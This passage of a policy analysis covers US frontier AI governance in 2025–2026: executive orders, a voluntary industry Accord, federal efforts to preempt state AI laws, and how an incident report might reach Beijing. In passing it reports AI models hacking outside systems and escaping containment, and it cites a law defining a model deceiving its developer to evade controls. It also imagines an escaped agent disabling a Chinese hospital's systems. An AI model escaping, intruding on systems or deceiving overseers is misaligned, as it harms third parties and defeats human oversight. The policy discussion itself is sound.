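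Other arguments are stronger. A company may show more to officials who cannot punish it, and the order promises confidentiality in return for access. The June order's threshold is also better designed than Biden's. A count of computing operations is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and it would miss a small model that was unusually good at hacking, which a test of hacking ability should catch. Voluntary measures are also quick. The signatories agreed on the Accord within about two months of the July incidents, while Congress has yet to pass a comparable law.

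These arguments are fairly convincing for tests before release, where a company can gain from a government's expertise, but much weaker for incidents. A company has the most reason to stay silent about embarrassing failures, which other people need to know about soonest. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems. The board committee in the Accord's fourth layer might have caught this, but under a voluntary system outsiders would have no way to know whether it had. A voluntary system is also supposed to be predictable for companies, and it isn't if the government can suddenly take a model offline.

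### How well competition explains these decisions

If competition with China drove the changes, official documents might be expected to mention it. The table covers the main texts.

| Document | Language about competition | Is China named? |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's order, January 2025 | None | No |
| Order on American leadership, January 2025 | "Global AI dominance", "global leader" | No |
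| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The title speaks of "winning the race" | Yes |
| Order on innovation and security, June 2026 | "Global AI dominance", theft by "adversaries" | No |

None of the three orders mentions China, but that is weak evidence that competition with China didn't influence them. A text about dominance implies a rival, and in Washington that rival is widely understood to be China. The day after the revocation, the Washington Times (2025) discussed it alongside a Chinese firm's new gains in AI. Trump himself has connected his reluctance to add guardrails with American leadership.

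The measures the Trump administration dropped included two that a government concerned mainly with China had good reason to keep. Under Biden's proposed cloud rule, it would have learned which foreign customers were training large models on American machines. Reports on how developers secured their model weights would have helped it guard against theft. Almost two years later, its rule on rented chips addressed the same problem as the cloud rule.

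Party politics explains the revocation better. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump revoked it along with dozens of unrelated Biden policies. Party politics also helps explain why Burns lasted only four days. Dislike of regulation explains much of what happened in the rest of 2025, including Lutnick's complaint and the refusal to accept global rules, as well as the 2026 clause against licensing. It cannot explain the export controls on Mythos and Fable.

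The influence of lobbying is harder to judge. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists "susceptibility to outside interests" among the administration's failings, along with the gutting of agencies and contradictory impulses on regulation. But companies took different positions. OpenAI urged more money for CAISI in its proposal for federal rules, published on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that proposal clause by clause. Companies can have selfish reasons for such requests, since one federal framework might replace several stricter state laws.

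Safety measures returned in 2026 while the rivalry with China was, if anything, getting sharper. The voluntary tests came within two weeks of the White House's accusation against Moonshot, and the Accord within a month of the charges against six Chinese companies. Mythos and the escaped agents are a more likely cause than any change in relations with China. Rivalry does fit the form of the measures, and it seems to explain what the US government keeps secret better than how much safety work it does. The main new tests are classified, an intelligence agency judges the results, and the published findings are mostly about Chinese models.

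### What is left to share

The Accord's four layers all report to someone inside the company, and none requires notifying the government, so the Accord does not create the domestic reporting rule that the incident channel depends on.

Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices, but that exchange faces a different obstacle because the government's newest methods for measuring hacking ability are classified. Public work such as DualChem would be easier to share, although a measure of chemical danger also has risks.

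A foreign institute also needs to know whom to contact. In 2026, Burns led CAISI for four days and Fall for three months, followed by an acting director who also had another agency to run. If the White House takes over, foreign partners may be able to reach someone who can speak for the president, but that person could also leave when the president does.

The same weakness has hurt cooperation with Britain. The two countries' institutes have agreed to share research and testing, and they assessed Kimi K3 together. But Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their newest models listed several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI. Because the American agency is small and unsettled, it has less to offer allies as well as rivals, and competition with China is a poor explanation for that.

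Stronger federal rules would not guarantee cooperation with China. Biden's reporting requirements were in force when US and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks led to no known exchange of test results.

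## Federal attempts to limit state AI laws

By early December 2026 no federal law had replaced the reporting duties that Trump revoked in January 2025. The binding safety duties on American frontier developers now come from the states, especially California. Since May 2025 Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to block these state laws, often arguing that the laws would help China win the AI race. If they succeed without creating federal duties, the US government will have less safety information to share.

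### Who can override a state law

Preemption is federal action that overrides or blocks state law. The Constitution ranks federal statutes above state ones, so Congress can preempt a state law by passing a statute that forbids it. A court can also find that a federal statute overrides a state law it doesn't mention, for example because nobody could obey both.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. The president can use one to have them sue a state or, where Congress allows it, attach conditions to grants. The state law stays in force until Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote in December 2025 that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President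 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The White House has asked Congress for a statute, which in effect concedes that the president lacks this authority.

### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

The first and broadest attempt came in May 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into a large budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decisions (Axios, 2025). It offered no federal safety rules in exchange. Senators first softened it by tying it to broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. In November Republican leaders again sought support for similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out.

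Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the Justice Department to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to list the onerous laws, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law firm Jenner & Block (2026) noted around May that the department had not yet published its evaluation. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by mid-June the White House had given no sign of withholding money from any state.

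The order named only one state law, Colorado's, which required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in areas such as lending and hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law on 9 April, and the Justice Department (2026) joined the suit two weeks later. The department based its case on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection rather than on federal preemption. It argued that the law violated this guarantee by making companies prevent unintended racial and sexual disparities while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

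Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement for the state's AI law on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices to the public, and EPIC complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast. The administration got some of what it wanted without a court test of the president's power, but Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025 and might have weakened it anyway.

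The White House also asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, sending it a framework on 20 March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, but courts can interpret the law differently.

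Meanwhile, Congress had begun work on a bargain in which states would give up some powers and developers would accept federal duties. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. They released their next version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Its ban on state laws has no time limit but covers fewer subjects: what developers must disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and decide what their own agencies buy.

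The July bill is narrower, but it targets the state laws that matter most for shared risks. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the June draft would have left Illinois's new law on large models in place. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill names that law as a target, along with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

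Neither version has become law. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed in August for a committee session on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus that month and that the president still opposed regulation.

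The bill may change again. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Democrats take control of the House in January, when a new Congress begins. If the bill hasn't passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### What the state laws require

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a developer of such a model has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects model weights and responds to incidents. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which outsiders would otherwise be unlikely to learn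 about.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the two laws with the federal bill as introduced in July.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
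| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Commerce Department |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None of its own | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting and audit rules; $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order |

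If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 sets a shorter deadline, and the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53's definition of an incident matters more than its reporting deadline. The law counts the theft of model weights or the loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model counts if the model deceives its developer to get around controls and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, California would probably not require a report.

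SB 53 also forbids developers from silencing or punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the summaries about internal use confidential.

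The Illinois legislature went further in May 2026, when it almost unanimously passed SB 315, which also requires an independent auditor to review whether developers follow their own policies. Trahan's office listed SB 315 among the existing state statutes in its July summary.

### Would a patchwork lose the race?

Trump argues that letting states complicate the rules for such an important industry is too risky in the race with China, according to ABC News. When the Justice Department joined the Colorado case, Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said that "America's success in the AI race will depend on removing barriers to innovation". Obernolte has said the FRONTIER Act would keep the United States the global leader in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

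If fifty states wrote different rules, companies could plausibly have to spend money on lawyers and engineers' time that a Chinese rival could spend on its models. But neither Shumate nor Obernolte estimated the cost, and the design of SB 53 suggests that it is modest for frontier developers. California's legislators noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A developer can publish the required report on a new model on the day of release, as part of a document it would have published anyway. The law requires no approval or waiting period.

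There is also little sign that SB 53 delayed American AI companies. The law was in force throughout 2026, and they continued to set records, most recently with Claude Fable 5.2 in November. They might have moved slightly faster without it, but nobody can observe that. The best-documented interruptions of the year came from the federal government, which forced Anthropic's Mythos and Fable offline and held up GPT-5.6.

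The burden on companies could grow as more states pass AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that state lawmakers had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. A company can handle different reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one everywhere, but it would be harder to comply if several states required different audits of the same model.

The patchwork argument is more convincing for laws on how people use AI, because these apply to many small firms without compliance staff. But the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those laws in place and displace a handful that apply to some of the world's richest companies, so it would remove little of the patchwork.

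China's rules are in some ways stricter than California's SB 53, which requires no approval before release. Since August 2023, a company in China has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated content. Since November 2025, operators of computer networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure.

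Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier despite these rules and a severe shortage of chips, so a duty to publish a safety plan and report disasters seems unlikely to make the United States lose its lead. The comparison is limited because much of the Chinese system exists to control political content, and the generative AI rules do not cover research or internal use. Beijing also sets the rules for the whole country, so China's experience with binding rules provides little evidence about the burden of complying with many different sets of them.

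The choice of targets also casts doubt on the race with China as the main motive. In the Justice Department's announcement about Colorado, another official attacked "woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion policies), and the legal argument concerned discrimination. The White House has said it will not target state laws that protect children and consumers, although these also impose costs on AI companies. Dislike of regulation, especially regulation like Colorado's, explains this pattern better than fear of China. In July 2025, all but one senator voted to drop the moratorium, despite the argument that the race required it.

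### The states' reply, and a case that doesn't rest on China

State legislators have mostly continued to work on AI laws. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democrat who sponsored the Illinois law, told the Associated Press, "we're pretty independent". The legislators' supporters argue that states are filling a gap left by Congress, and that a weak federal law would be worse than none if it stopped states from doing more. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

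This criticism was fair to the ten-year moratorium, which offered nothing in return, but it is less fair to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. The act would make loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess their safety continuously, with access to unredacted records. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

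The best argument for a national standard is the need to respond to emergencies. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the government for being caught by surprise in 2026 and relying on powers not designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the affected company. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a dangerous model for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days after a written finding. The company could demand a hearing, and the president could not use other powers to restrict a model on the same grounds. A state would struggle to run such a system because it lacks access to classified intelligence, and its orders would affect users across the country.

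A uniform federal standard also has benefits that do not depend on competition with China. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity among the sponsors' reasons for the June draft. A single federal office would see patterns across companies that separate state offices could miss.

The bill has two weaknesses that could limit safety information. First, the Commerce Department would have up to 180 days to set up its reporting system, but the section on state laws does not set a later start date. If California and New York had to stop enforcing their reporting rules immediately, the country could go six months without working mandatory reporting. Congress could fix this by keeping the state duties until the federal ones begin. Second, the June draft included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the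 summary of the July bill mentions none. California's protections would probably survive, because whistleblowing is not one of the subjects that states would be barred from regulating.

Trahan's floor would preserve stronger state laws, so rules would still vary somewhat between states. Someone would also have to decide whether a state's law is stronger than the federal one. For example, a state might require faster reports about fewer kinds of incident, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that protects the public more.

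At least one proposal would require federal reporting without limiting the states. This separate House bill, introduced in June, would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). These reports would help the federal government judge a model before it did harm, but they would be harder to share with China than a warning about an accident.

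### One incident report from California to Beijing

Until Congress acts, state laws are the only ones in the United States that specifically require frontier developers to report AI safety incidents. States cannot easily share those reports with foreign governments. The Constitution bars them from making treaties and requires them to get Congress's consent for other agreements with foreign powers. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law about Nazi-era insurance policies because it interfered with the president's diplomacy. California has signed climate memorandums with Chinese authorities, so informal contact is possible, but sending Beijing a confidential report about an American company's failure would be a much bigger step.

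A warning would therefore normally have to go through Washington. Suppose an agent built by a Californian company escapes from a test and disables the appointment system of a hospital in Chengdu, and a patient is injured because treatment comes too late. The table traces the incident report under the law as of December 2026.

| Stage | What has to happen | Where the report could stop |
|---|---|---|
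| 1. Detection | The company notices the escape and connects it to the hospital | SB 53 sets a deadline for reporting an incident, but none for discovering it |
| 2. Classification | The company accepts that its model's escape caused the injury | It could blame the hospital's own software, or not know about the patient |
| 3. Report to the state | The company tells the Office of Emergency Services | It has 15 days, and may decide that a $1 million fine costs less than the publicity |
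| 4. State to Washington | California forwards the report | The law permits this but does not require it |
| 5. Inside Washington | The report reaches the officials who run the incident channel | Neither government has said publicly who they are |
| 6. Decision to warn | An official decides that Beijing should know | The threshold is undefined, and the official may want to protect an American company or its secrets |
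| 7. Arrival in Beijing | A Chinese official receives the warning, believes it and alerts the hospital | The recipient may suspect a cover story for espionage |

The second stage is the most likely to prevent the report. If the hospital's staff had used paper records and nobody had been hurt, the company could probably have legally stayed silent about an American AI system breaking into a Chinese hospital. The patient's injury makes the report compulsory, but the company would have to learn about the injury from China, perhaps from news reports.

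There are ways around some of these obstacles. An employee on the company's safety team could go directly to a federal authority, and SB 53 would protect them if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law by failing to report. SB 53 also lets any member of the public, which might include the hospital, report an incident. But California has to review only developers' reports and can ignore the rest.

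Rivalry with China matters mainly at the last two stages. Slow detection, a narrow definition and an optional handover could each stop the warning before anyone in Washington had to decide whether to help a competitor. The same obstacles would delay a warning about a hospital in Toronto, much as Australia waited months to learn of the Medicare incident.

The FRONTIER Act would remove several of these obstacles. The company would have to report the escape directly to the Commerce Department even if nobody was injured, and it would have 72 hours to do so once it had good reason to believe the escape had happened. Officials there would still have to pass the report on to whoever answers the line to Beijing. The bill would require the department to limit access to people with a "specific need to know", without mentioning foreign governments. A cautious official could read that as a reason to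 keep the report in Washington, so Congress would need to add a clause allowing the government to share a short version with a country whose systems were affected.
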